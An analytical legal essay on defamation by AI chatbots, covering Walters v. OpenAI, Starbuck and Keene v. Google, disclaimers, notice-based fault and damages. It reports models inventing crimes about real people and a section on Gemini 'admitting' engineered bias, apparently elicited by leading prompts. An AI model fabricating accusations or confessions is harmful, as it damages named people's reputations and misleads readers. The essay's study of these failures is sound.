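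Further prompts produced what looked like the full text of a complaint in a case called Gottlieb v. Walters. Alan Gottlieb is the foundation's founder. The text accused Walters of spending the foundation's money on himself and manipulating bank statements to hide it. No such case existed, and Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or managed its finances.

Riehl searched for news of the accusation and found none, and the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked ChatGPT about press coverage, the reply gave a "knowledge cutoff date" of September 2021, twenty months before the foundation sued. Riehl also contacted Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl established within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts again, and ChatGPT did not repeat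 the accusation.

Riehl had twice accepted terms of use stating that outputs might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". Throughout the chat, the page displayed a warning below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also knew from experience that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers.

### Why Walters lost

Walters sued in June 2023. OpenAI moved to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, arguing that AI-generated content is by its nature "probabilistic and not always factual" and that responsible users check it before relying on it or sharing it. Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion without giving reasons in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (Cason, 2024). OpenAI later asked her for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties have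 no genuine dispute about any important fact. She granted it on several grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

Her first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken it as stating "actual facts". Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her explanation that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, she relied on the general warnings, ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, the cutoff date, Riehl's earlier experience of fabrications, and the real complaint in his possession.

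Walters also failed to show negligence. Under Georgia defamation law, a publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher with the profession's usual skill and experience would. Walters produced no evidence of what that standard required. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing this kind of error, and Walters called nobody to contradict him. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. Judge Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, however careful it had been, which would be strict liability rather than negligence.

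Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it. But much of this part of the ruling reflects what the plaintiff failed to prove. A plaintiff whose expert identified a specific, affordable safeguard that OpenAI had left out would have a better chance of reaching a jury.

On actual malice, Cason found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights. Walters had argued that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one, and that a defendant can't make someone a public figure that way. The objection seems fair, but it did not persuade her. She required evidence that OpenAI had known that the particular output was probably false, and knowing that ChatGPT made mistakes in general was not enough. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public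 Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes her finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing".

Finally, Walters could not recover any damages. He had testified that the output did not harm him, and according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), this admission also defeated his claim for presumed damages over an accusation of crime. He could not obtain punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires. Walters had replied that a retraction would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth. He would also have needed to prove actual malice to receive presumed or punitive damages, because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest.

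Walters would therefore have lost even if Cason had found that the output asserted facts, so the ruling is a weak precedent on disclaimers. It also doesn't bind other judges, because it came from a county trial court. Goldman thinks the case was so poor that it offers only "limited insights" into when developers might be liable.

### Which test decided the case

OpenAI had argued that the output was harmless under two tests. Under the objective test, a court asks how a reasonable reader would understand the statement, and under the subjective test, whether the actual reader believed it. Cason ruled for OpenAI on both, and Gibson Dunn, one of the firms that represented OpenAI, says she adopted all of its arguments.

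The judge's finding about what Riehl himself believed was the more doubtful one. At summary judgment, a judge must view the facts in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, here Walters. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) listed dozens of passages in which Riehl testified that the accusation seemed plausible. Riehl called it "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He had consulted his business partner, who agreed that it could be true and suggested asking Gottlieb.

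OpenAI relied on other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl said he had known at once that the summary of the Ferguson complaint was wrong. Both accounts could be accurate, because Riehl could have known that ChatGPT wasn't describing the Ferguson complaint and still wondered whether it had found another lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that he had suspected something like this, but argued that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. A jury might have found that he partly believed the accusation for about an hour.

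The objective test was a safer basis for the decision, partly because it allows the reader "time for reflection", a phrase Quinn Emanuel quotes from the order. A brief suspicion matters less if a reasonable person would have checked before accepting the story. But Cason's reasonable reader was much like Riehl. This reader had the real complaint available, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and had just learned that it could not open the link. Without those facts, the finding would rest almost entirely on the general warnings, and Cason did not have to decide whether those would have been enough alone.

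The statement about the link was probably the most useful warning because it concerned this particular answer. But ChatGPT's later replies contradicted it, and Riehl testified that they were so convincing that he stopped believing ChatGPT lacked internet access. Many chatbots can now search the web, so developers in newer cases often won't have such a warning as evidence.

### The gossip who adds a warning

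Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, compared OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who begins a story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". Such a gossip is still liable for defamation. Monroe argued that if disclaimers were enough, anyone could avoid liability by adding them liberally to an accusation.

OpenAI answered that judges must give weight to cautionary language, and it cited four cases in which courts had done so. One concerned a report full of phrases such as "we do not know" and "we believe". In another, an investor had predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. Monroe replied that the speakers in these cases had qualified the statement itself, or had offered an opinion or a prediction. ChatGPT had presented the accusation against Walters as plain fact, and the warning was a general one shown beside every answer.

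Monroe also cited a Georgia precedent, Smith v. Stewart, in which a woman sued over a character in a novel. The appeals court held in 2008 that calling a book fiction does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take parts of it as facts about a real person. Monroe argued that the rule should apply even more strongly to ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers to the public as a research tool.

OpenAI's best reply relied on the context in which Riehl saw the output. Its warning specifically mentioned false information about people and was on the screen while he typed. He had the source document and could check the answer in minutes. In its final brief in April 2025, OpenAI said the "undisputed record" showed no defamatory meaning, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Georgia radio host has no evidence to support defamation claim* (2025). This is a good argument in Riehl's case, but it depends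 on much more than the disclaimer, including his access to the source document.

As a general rule, Monroe's argument is stronger. A warning that appears beside every answer can't help readers tell a false sentence from a true one. If 98 of every 100 factual statements from a chatbot are correct, even a reader who takes the warning seriously should think the next statement is very probably true. The chatbot may be much less reliable about a private person whose name hardly appears in its training data, but readers can't learn that from the warning either. A message that the model has no reliable information about this person would be far more useful.

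The gossip comparison is imperfect because somebody started the rumour, so listeners may suspect it has some basis, whereas an experienced chatbot user knows that an output may have none. But this only helps the developer when the reader has that experience, and a developer can't easily rely on public scepticism about chatbots while advertising them as accurate. Quinn Emanuel suggests that courts may hesitate to give disclaimers much weight because developers increasingly market these products as powerful research assistants.

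Disclaimers can also be used against developers as evidence of fault. Monroe argued that they showed actual malice, because a company that constantly warns of false outputs must know that it is spreading them. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI argued that the warnings showed care, not recklessness, and Cason agreed. The dispute still shows why a developer would prefer to describe errors in general terms. A warning about a particular person might help readers more, but it would also be evidence that the developer knew of a specific problem.

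Terms of use may assign responsibility for outputs to users, but the person an output defames is usually not the user and never agreed to the terms. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) considers a model that systematically defames a public figure. If the terms determined who was liable, it would be the users who received the false statements, a result the paper calls "absurd".

Small-print disclaimers can also fail under American consumer law. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on unfair and deceptive business practices, discusses a case about the payment company FleetCor's advertisements for fuel savings. The court held that disclaimers in "tiny, inscrutable print" did not correct the overall impression the advertisements gave. The paper suggests that courts could reason the same way about AI products that invite people to rely on their advice. The case is only an analogy, because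 consumer law protects customers and not the people they read about, but in both fields the court has to decide what an ordinary person would understand from the whole presentation.

Google has since made the disclaimer argument for a product with a much wider audience. In the Illinois case over AI Overviews, one of which described a man as serving a life sentence for multiple murders, Google was still relying on its disclaimers in January 2026, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). It can't rely on special knowledge like Riehl's, because anyone can search for a name. In Delaware, Judge Adams refused in July 2026 to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim against Google, and left the effect of disclaimers to be proved later. The Munich court rejected the argument that users know to check.

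### What users do with warnings

Whether ordinary users treat outputs as fact is partly an empirical question, and there is little direct evidence on disclaimers. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, ran a survey experiment with 52 participants, who each read about ten short paragraphs on finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted the text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, producing 378 sets of ratings.

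Average trust was 3.94 out of 5 overall and 3.84 for the paragraphs about AI, whose disclaimer read "may be inaccurate or incomplete". The disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference to how much participants said it influenced them. One participant said the warning increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

These results fit the idea that people ignore routine warnings, but they are weak evidence for it. Participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those who saw the banner. People can't sensibly report the influence of a warning they never saw, so the question probably measured something else. The sample was also mostly male and highly educated, and none of the paragraphs accused a real person of anything.

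The evidence on whether people check sources is better. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the March 2025 Google searches of 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. When a results page had an AI summary, users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

The low click rates make it difficult to argue that readers usually verify an AI summary by opening its sources. Cason's reasonable user, who would not believe an accusation "without attempting to verify it", looks more like a journalist with a professional reason to check than a typical search engine user. But low click rates don't prove that people believed what they read. Some searches are trivial, and a user who distrusts a summary may ignore it. People who get summaries may also be asking different kinds of questions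 from people who don't.

Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that as chatbots become more accurate and familiar, users will be more likely to accept their answers without checking, regardless of disclaimers. If so, a warning that seemed informative in 2023, when fabrications were common, would be a weaker defence for a model that seldom makes mistakes. Publicity about hallucinations could make users more sceptical, but the improvement in accuracy since 2023 gives them good reason to trust outputs more, including the few that are false.

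### The same sentence and three readers

Suppose a model falsely states that a bookkeeper "pleaded guilty in 2019 to stealing from a former employer". She is a private person, and nobody has ever accused her of theft.

A lawyer who worked for that employer in 2019 asks a chatbot about her. He uses chatbots every day, has seen them invent court cases, and knows there was no theft. He is in much the same position as Riehl, and a claim based on his reading alone should fail under either test. That result seems right because he thinks no worse of her.

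Suppose a neighbour searches for the bookkeeper's name and reads the sentence in an AI summary at the top of the results. The neighbour has heard that AI makes mistakes but has no reason to suspect one here, and doesn't open the links. A reasonable person would probably take the sentence as a statement of fact. The developer couldn't point to any special knowledge on the neighbour's part, so its defence would rest on its general disclaimer. If everyone who searches for the bookkeeper sees the same summary, a court can also consider how an ordinary member of the public would read it, as it does with newspapers.

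The third reader is an employer considering her for a job. The developer could argue that a reasonable employer would check such a serious accusation, and a court following Walters might agree. But Riehl had a copy of the complaint to check the output against, and the employer has no equivalent document. If a search finds no conviction, the record may just be hard to find, and the employer's quickest way to avoid the doubt is to hire someone else.

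The employer may reject the bookkeeper without believing the accusation. If two candidates are equally good, even a 10% chance that one of them is a thief is a reason to choose the other. A disclaimer that lowers the employer's confidence in the accusation from 90% to 10% could therefore still leave the bookkeeper without the job. Under the subjective test, the employer's honest testimony that "I never really believed it" could defeat her claim, even though she lost the job because of the output.

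## What the company knew, and when

In an American defamation claim, the claimant must prove fault as well as a false statement that readers take as fact. Fault depends on how much care the developer took or on what its staff knew when the output appeared. This test is awkward to apply when nobody at the company wrote the sentence or saw it before the user did. In 2026, two American courts let claims against Google go ahead over outputs that allegedly continued after the claimants had complained. Neither has yet decided whether Google was at fault.

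### Whose state of mind counts

The Supreme Court ruled in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) that states cannot make publishers liable to private claimants without fault. This makes negligence the minimum standard, at least on matters of public concern.

Public figures must prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires proof that the defendant actually had "serious doubts" about the truth, so a publisher who carelessly believes a false story is negligent but not reckless. The proof must also be "clear and convincing", a heavier burden than the usual balance of probabilities. Public figures face these stricter requirements partly because they can reply publicly. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in Walters v. OpenAI noted that Walters's large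 radio audience gave him a way to counteract false statements.

The same rules probably cover chatbots. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that the Constitution likely protects AI output much as it protects human writing, and that defamation law limits both.

When the defendant is a company, the claimant has to show that particular people there had the required knowledge. Adams, the Delaware judge in Starbuck v. Google, quoted an earlier ruling that the state of mind must be "brought home" to those with "responsibility for the publication". The rule comes from New York Times v. Sullivan, the 1964 case in which the Supreme Court created the actual malice standard. The newspaper had printed a civil rights advertisement with several errors that articles in its own files would have revealed. The Court held that having those articles on file did not prove the newspaper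 knew of the errors, because the claimant had to show what the people responsible for the advertisement knew.

A language model makes this much harder to show. A developer may have an accurate article about someone in its training data, or even link to one beside the output, but that looks a lot like having the articles in the newspaper's files. The engineers who trained the model have probably never heard of the person, and the staff who handle complaints learn of an output only after it appears. A court will therefore almost never find an employee who doubted a sentence before a model first produced it.

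The judge in Walters held that knowing a model makes mistakes in general doesn't establish what a company knew about a particular statement. But if a man writes to the company with a list of ten crimes the model has attributed to him, and shows that it invented all ten, the staff who read his letter have good reason to think an eleventh would be false too.

### Volokh's two routes

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) set out two ways to establish a company's fault when no employee wrote the false statement. One depends on notice to the company and the other on careless design.

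The notice route begins when someone tells the developer that its model is producing a particular false statement. If the developer doesn't stop it, the company keeps publishing a statement that its employees know is false. A complaint to a newspaper usually arrives too late to show what the editor knew, because the paper has already been distributed. A chatbot publishes the statement again whenever somebody asks, so a complaint about one output warns the company about later ones. Volokh discusses this route in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, an instalment of his article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Public figures can use this route because it aims to prove actual malice.

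Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent scholarship, uses his term for it, "notice-and-blocking". Without retraining the model, the developer could add a filter between the model and the user that blocks any output containing both the person's name and the accusation. It is uncertain how reliably such a filter would work.

A notice doesn't prove that the output is false, since a convicted fraudster could send the same letter as Holmen. American courts have long accepted that a publisher need not believe a denial, and staff who ignore a bare denial may simply have disbelieved it. A notice is much more useful if the developer can check it, for instance because it quotes the output, gives the prompt and the date, and points out that the article the model cited doesn't exist. Staff who read a letter like that and do nothing would struggle to say that they had no serious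 doubts about the output.

A claim of negligent design suits private people, who need to prove only negligence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh compares such a claim to a product liability case about a defective design. According to Jotwell, he builds on work by another scholar, Brown, who proposed a products liability approach to AI defamation.

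In an American design-defect case, the claimant typically has to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have prevented the injury without unacceptable drawbacks. For a false output, that might be software that checks whether a cited article exists, or that compares a summary with the page it links to before anyone sees it. The claimant would need evidence that the safeguard was available at the time and would have caught this output. The developer could reply that the safeguard would also have suppressed many true answers, such as those about people who really were convicted.

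#### The strict liability objection

The judge in Walters refused to treat releasing an imperfect model as negligent in itself, because that would impose strict liability (liability without fault), which Gertz forbids for at least some claims.

Design liability avoids the objection if the claimant names the missing safeguard and shows that a careful company would have used it. It could still come close to strict liability in practice, because an expert with hindsight can nearly always describe a filter that would have caught a particular sentence. A jury that hears about only that sentence may not consider the thousands of others the developer also had to worry about.

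Volokh concedes that lay judges and juries may have to evaluate complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible, but notes that they already do so for cars, medicines and surgery. The comparison is fair, but a car usually stays on sale for years, while a developer may replace an AI model several times before a trial. The jury would then have to decide what was feasible for a system no longer in use. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* adds that allowing some claims will bring many more, "sound or not".

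*The First Stab Theory*, Volokh's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, considers what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable first attempt at the user's research, which the user then refines. This is a better argument against design liability than against notice-and-blocking. A developer that fears a lawsuit over any error might stop answering questions about people altogether, and users would lose many useful first attempts. They lose very little when the developer blocks one accusation that it has good reason to think is false.

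"Defamation by Hallucination", a Jotwell review of Volokh's article, describes hallucinations as guesses that are "false yet proffered as true". In its example, a user asks which crimes a named professor has been convicted of, and the model answers with an invented list. A person who answered that way would be reckless almost by definition, because they would know they were guessing. When a model answers, there may be no person who knows the answer is a guess. But the developer did choose whether the model should answer or decline when it has no information about someone, and a design claim would be about that choice.

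### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a conservative filmmaker and activist in Tennessee who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. According to his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, filed in October 2025, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. He alleges that Bard cited articles, videos and books that did not exist and, when asked, generated arguments for executing him.

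Starbuck posted about this on X on 13 December 2023 and tagged Google, its chief executive and its chief scientist. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day, and he emailed her about the problem. On 22 February 2024 he posted again and tagged a senior director of Bard, who then followed his account. Sonnenberg resigned on 23 February and wrote the next day, "Sorry I couldn't help you with this, Robby. I tried."

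Starbuck's lawyers then wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The complaint states that Google's legal support team confirmed receipt.

He is suing over 22 outputs. The first came on 14 August, two days after the second letter. Fifteen came in the first eight days, and the last came on 17 October. They were produced by Gemini, which had absorbed Bard, and by a related chatbot called Gemma. They include accusations of raping a minor, a 2001 conviction for assault, and a guilty plea after he supposedly shot a man in the leg over a parking space. Four connected him with the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when he says he was in Tennessee. Google did not contend that any of the 22 were true.

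Starbuck uses Bard's statements only as evidence that Google had known about the problem since 2023, although Claims Journal (2026) reported the ruling as if he were suing over them.

#### Google's three arguments

On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so she did not have to decide that question. Google argued instead that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, damages or actual malice.

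Google objected to Starbuck's publication claim because he had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, reported that Google also accused him of deliberately misusing the tools to make them hallucinate. Starbuck responded that a woman had asked him about sexual assault accusations after a member of her mothers' group looked him up on Google's AI, and that a stranger had believed he took part in the Capitol riot. Adams held that he did not have to name these people at this stage, but acknowledged that publication might be difficult to prove later.

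Google also relied on the subjective test from Walters, which asks whether the actual reader believed the statement. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require belief. That rule would help someone like the bookkeeper whom an employer rejects without believing the accusation.

Google argued that Tennessee law applied and does not presume harm. Adams didn't need to choose between the two states' laws, because emotional distress is enough to show harm in Tennessee, and Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family.

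Actual malice was the harder issue, since both sides agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck was a public figure. Google argued that its disclaimers ruled out malice. Adams declined to consider disclaimers that were not in the complaint, and she distinguished Walters because OpenAI had received no warning before the output. Google then attacked the two letters, arguing that Starbuck had not attached them or explained what they said, had sent them to lawyers rather than engineers, and had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem.

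Adams answered that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for policing the outputs, and that those people might have done nothing although they could have acted. She would not assume that the legal department was the wrong recipient, because managing an AI tool is "certainly a team effort". She also found hardly any precedent on how the "brought home" rule applies to AI.

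The first possibility is somewhat unlikely. Both letters predate all 22 outputs, so they could have identified the same accusations only if earlier outputs had contained them. That is easy to believe of the Capitol riot claim, which came up repeatedly, but less so of the parking-space shooting, which appears only once in the complaint.

It is unclear whether Starbuck needs such an exact match. If he does, a developer would face less legal risk from a model that invents a new accusation every day than from one that keeps repeating the same accusation, which seems perverse. It makes more sense to ask whether the staff knew that Google's models kept falsely accusing Starbuck in particular of crimes. If so, they had reason to doubt any new accusation against him. Google could fairly reply that it would then have to block nearly everything its models might write about him and wrongdoing. That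 seems a reasonable demand, given what he alleges.

Adams also noted that the model had fabricated its sources, and that courts can treat fabrication as evidence of malice. That reasoning from earlier cases is harder to apply to a model, because a journalist who makes up an article knows it, but there may be no employee who knows that a model has made one up.

### A model's statements about itself

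The evidence in the case also includes Gemini outputs that Starbuck's lawyers call admissions. In September 2025, Gemini produced text stating that it had delivered false information about Starbuck to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users". It also described its errors as "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A later output stated that Google's motive was to silence a critic of its censorship policies.

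Google pointed out that the complaint describes a model that constantly produces falsehoods about Starbuck, yet asks the court to believe its statement about bias. It suggested that manipulative prompts had led to that statement. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson making a similar point when Starbuck sued: "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading".

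Adams nevertheless accepted both statements for now. She thought it possible that the model tracked its users, counted them correctly and output the number without manipulation. She also thought it possible that the model could review its own programming and that its output accurately described what it found. Rejecting the statements would have meant drawing inferences in Google's favour, which a judge can't do on a motion to dismiss. The user count mattered because it let her infer that people other than Starbuck had received the outputs.

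These statements are close to worthless as evidence of what happened. A chatbot normally can't see other people's conversations and has no record of why its developer trained it in a particular way. It writes about itself by predicting likely words, just as ChatGPT did about Holmen. If a user asks whether executives told it to lie, a confession is one plausible continuation, especially after a long conversation about lies. Volokh calls the admissions "red herrings" in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), though he thinks that continuing to publish after notice might show actual malice.

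The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* also gives reasons to doubt them. In 2023, Bard produced text saying that Google had acknowledged its errors and apologised to Starbuck. His lawyers say Google never apologised, so by their account a Google model had already made a false statement about Google's actions. The user count is suspicious too. The complaint groups it with outputs from 9 September but also treats it as current on the day of filing, more than six weeks later. A real count would presumably have risen by then, and someone reporting one would not write "approximately" before a number as exact as 2,843,917.

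Google's records should settle both points. Its logs may show how many people asked about Starbuck and what answers they received, and its training documents and internal messages may show whether anyone targeted him. The lawyers can request these records in discovery. Once they have them, the text the model generated about its own outputs should hardly matter.

A better lead is the complaint's claim that Bard generated arguments for executing Starbuck but refused a similar request about "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One pair of prompts proves very little about bias, since the model may have had stronger safeguards for a famous politician. But an expert could run the same comparison with hundreds of names.

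The admissions survived because Delaware requires little at the pleading stage. Its courts ask whether a claimant could conceivably win, which Adams takes to mean whether a win is possible, and they let claimants allege malice in general terms. Volokh and Bambauer call these pleading rules "unusually permissive". The requirement of clear and convincing proof applies later. Starbuck has proved nothing so far, and Adams wrote that she expressed "no agreement with the truth" of his allegations.

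### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked in prison as an FBI informant against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. Hall was later convicted, and Keene's conviction was removed from his record. Keene wrote a memoir about the experience, which Apple TV turned into the series *Black Bird*.

Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from the ruling in Keene's case, issued on 14 September 2026 by Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois. Keene alleges that Google searches between 24 May and 27 June 2025 produced at least four false AI Overviews about him. Two appeared when people searched for his net worth and described him as serving life without parole, one for "multiple convictions" and the other for murdering three women. A third,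 in answer to a search asking whether he was still alive, described him as serving a life sentence in a prison in Butner, North Carolina.

Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim. The model had most likely attached Hall's story to Keene, which would make this a case of confusion, as with the two Jefferys in the Battle case against Microsoft.

Durkin let Keene continue with his claims over these three outputs. His claim over the fourth, which said he "was convicted of drug trafficking", did not go forward, presumably because the statement was close to his real guilty plea.

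Google had relied on Walters and on its own disclaimer. Durkin set the disclaimer aside because Keene's lawyer had run test searches and found no disclaimer, which left a factual dispute for later. He thought Walters was a very different case, because someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts and gets none of the warning signs that Riehl had. Google had also argued that users could check the linked page. Durkin reasoned that a citation discourages checking, because it suggests that the summary is reliable and that no further research is needed. This is consistent with the Pew data, in which users almost never opened the links in a summary.

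Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable. Durkin's ruling is therefore somewhat better evidence that claims like these can succeed than the Delaware ruling is, though he also assumed the allegations were true.

#### Complaints and apologies

Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May 2025, on 31 May, and again after 27 June. He alleges that each time Google apologised and called the statements errors by its AI. That could be powerful evidence, because a company that has apologised for a statement can't easily claim later that it believed it. But Keene also has to show who apologised, because the "brought home" rule concerns what the people who control AI Overviews knew, and a customer support agent who sends a standard reply may not be one of them.

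Bot Mutiny reports that Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 tries to prove it by showing that the errors continued for seventeen months. It alleges that on 15 June 2026, almost a year after his third complaint, an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner. If a court accepts this, Google will find it hard to argue that it had no warning of that statement.

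The old complaints less clearly cover the other new outputs. In July 2026 an Overview called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer". On 27 September, 13 days after Durkin's ruling, another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and the next day a third said he was sentenced in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene says he never sold guns and was no kingpin. But these outputs exaggerate a real drug conviction, and Google would not have learned from a complaint about a false life sentence that the gun claims were false too. Keene might do better to argue that after three complaints and a lawsuit, Google should have been checking everything its model wrote about him, though that sounds more like negligence than actual malice.

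Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny.

### What Google could have done with each notice

The notices in the two cases differ in how easily Google could have checked them and acted on them.

| Notice | What it told Google | What Google could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck's posts and emails, December 2023 to February 2024 | Bard was making false statements about him, including a link to Richard Spencer | Tried to open the cited articles, found that they did not exist, and blocked the claims |
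| Starbuck's lawyers' letters, 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Google's AI tools were still defaming him; neither side gave the court the letters | Blocked the listed accusations if there was a list; otherwise asked for one, or stopped the models from answering questions about crimes by him |
| Keene's three complaints, May to June 2025 or soon after | AI Overviews were falsely describing him as a prisoner serving life | Compared the Overview with the linked Wikipedia page, and switched off Overviews for searches about him |

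Keene's complaints look the most useful. They concerned one product and a few statements, and an employee could have confirmed the error in minutes by reading a single page. Google could also have removed the Overview and kept the ordinary search results, so users would have lost very little.

Starbuck's early posts were about as easy to check, but they concerned different accusations in a product that Google soon merged into another. Adams let him use them because the newer product might share the older one's design, but they are still fairly weak evidence about outputs from August 2025. His letters could be much stronger evidence because of their timing, depending on what they say. If they quote particular outputs and explain why each is false, Google had two weeks after the first letter to act before the first output in the lawsuit. If they complain only generally about defamation, Google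 can argue that it didn't know what to block.

American law limits how far a developer can protect itself by not reading complaints. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper that deliberately avoids learning the truth can be acting with actual malice, although failing to investigate isn't enough on its own. A company that sends every complaint to an inbox nobody opens would therefore risk liability, but a claimant would still have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

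Liability based on notice doesn't cover the first false statement a model makes about someone, and a private person may learn of that statement only after losing a job over it. A claimant harmed before any complaint has to argue instead that the developer designed the model carelessly. Neither of the cases against Google is likely to test that argument. Starbuck and Keene both have to prove actual malice, so a court could decide either case without ruling on which safeguards a careful developer would have built.

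## Proving harm, and how American claims end

If Starbuck or Keene proves that Google was at fault, a jury will still have to decide what harm the false statements caused him. American law recognises several kinds of loss, with different rules of proof.

Suppose again that a model falsely states that a bookkeeper pleaded guilty to stealing from a former employer. If a company withdraws a job offer because of it, her lost wages are special damages, a specific financial loss that the statement caused. She has to prove the amount and the cause. She may also claim for emotional distress, which she would usually prove with her own testimony or a doctor's. Presumed damages compensate her for lost reputation without proof that anyone thought worse of her. Courts allow them because this harm is hard to prove, since people seldom say that they have stopped trusting someone.

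Courts presume harm from certain accusations, which lawyers call defamation per se. These include accusations of serious crime and of dishonesty at work, so the sentence about the bookkeeper qualifies on both grounds. But under Gertz, a private claimant who proves only negligence can't recover presumed or punitive damages when the statement involves a matter of public concern. She has to prove actual injury, which the Supreme Court said can include humiliation and mental anguish.

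Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985) may help people whom a chatbot defames in private. A credit agency told five subscribers that a Vermont building firm had filed for bankruptcy. In fact, a former employee of the firm had filed, and a 17-year-old the agency paid to review court papers had confused the two. The jury awarded the firm $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the awards stand without proof of actual malice, because a confidential report to five readers about one firm's finances was not a matter of public concern.

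A chatbot's answer to one employer about one bookkeeper looks fairly similar. The developer would reply that crime is a matter of public concern no matter who commits it, and many courts would probably agree.

Even when the law presumes harm, a jury can award a single dollar if it thinks the statement did no damage. A claimant who admits to having suffered no harm, as Walters did, may get nothing. Some states allow compensation for distress only if the claimant's reputation also suffered, but in Tennessee distress is enough, which helped Starbuck.

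### Why the harm is hard to trace

A claimant suing over a chatbot's statement has to show that a particular reader saw a particular output and did something because of it. A newspaper, by contrast, prints the same words for all its readers and knows roughly how many copies it sold.

If an employer asks a chatbot about the bookkeeper in March, reads the accusation and hires someone else, the employer probably won't tell her why. If she becomes suspicious in June and types in the same question, she may get a different answer, because the model's output is partly random and the developer may have updated the model since. Whether the June answer is harmless or false, it doesn't prove what the employer saw in March.

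The developer may still have the March answer in its logs, but she normally can't demand them until her lawsuit reaches discovery, and she needs enough facts to get that far. By then the developer may have deleted the logs, unless she warned it early that she might sue. Even a complete log would show only what the employer read. To prove why she didn't get the job, she would need the employer's testimony, and an employer who rejected someone over an unchecked chatbot answer has reasons not to admit it.

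Claims over AI Overviews are a little easier to prove, because many people may see similar text about the same person. Keene's amended complaint names people who it says saw the same or similar results, Bot Mutiny reports. It also states that the results were "accessible to tens of millions of users daily", which is much weaker evidence, since most of those users never searched for him. The complaint is unclear about what he lost, because its first page claims at least $2.5 million and a later passage asks for "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas.

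### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a company that sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota, has the most concrete losses of any claimant so far. Around 2 September 2024, its employees discovered that Google was telling people the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms and several lenders, but never Wolf River.

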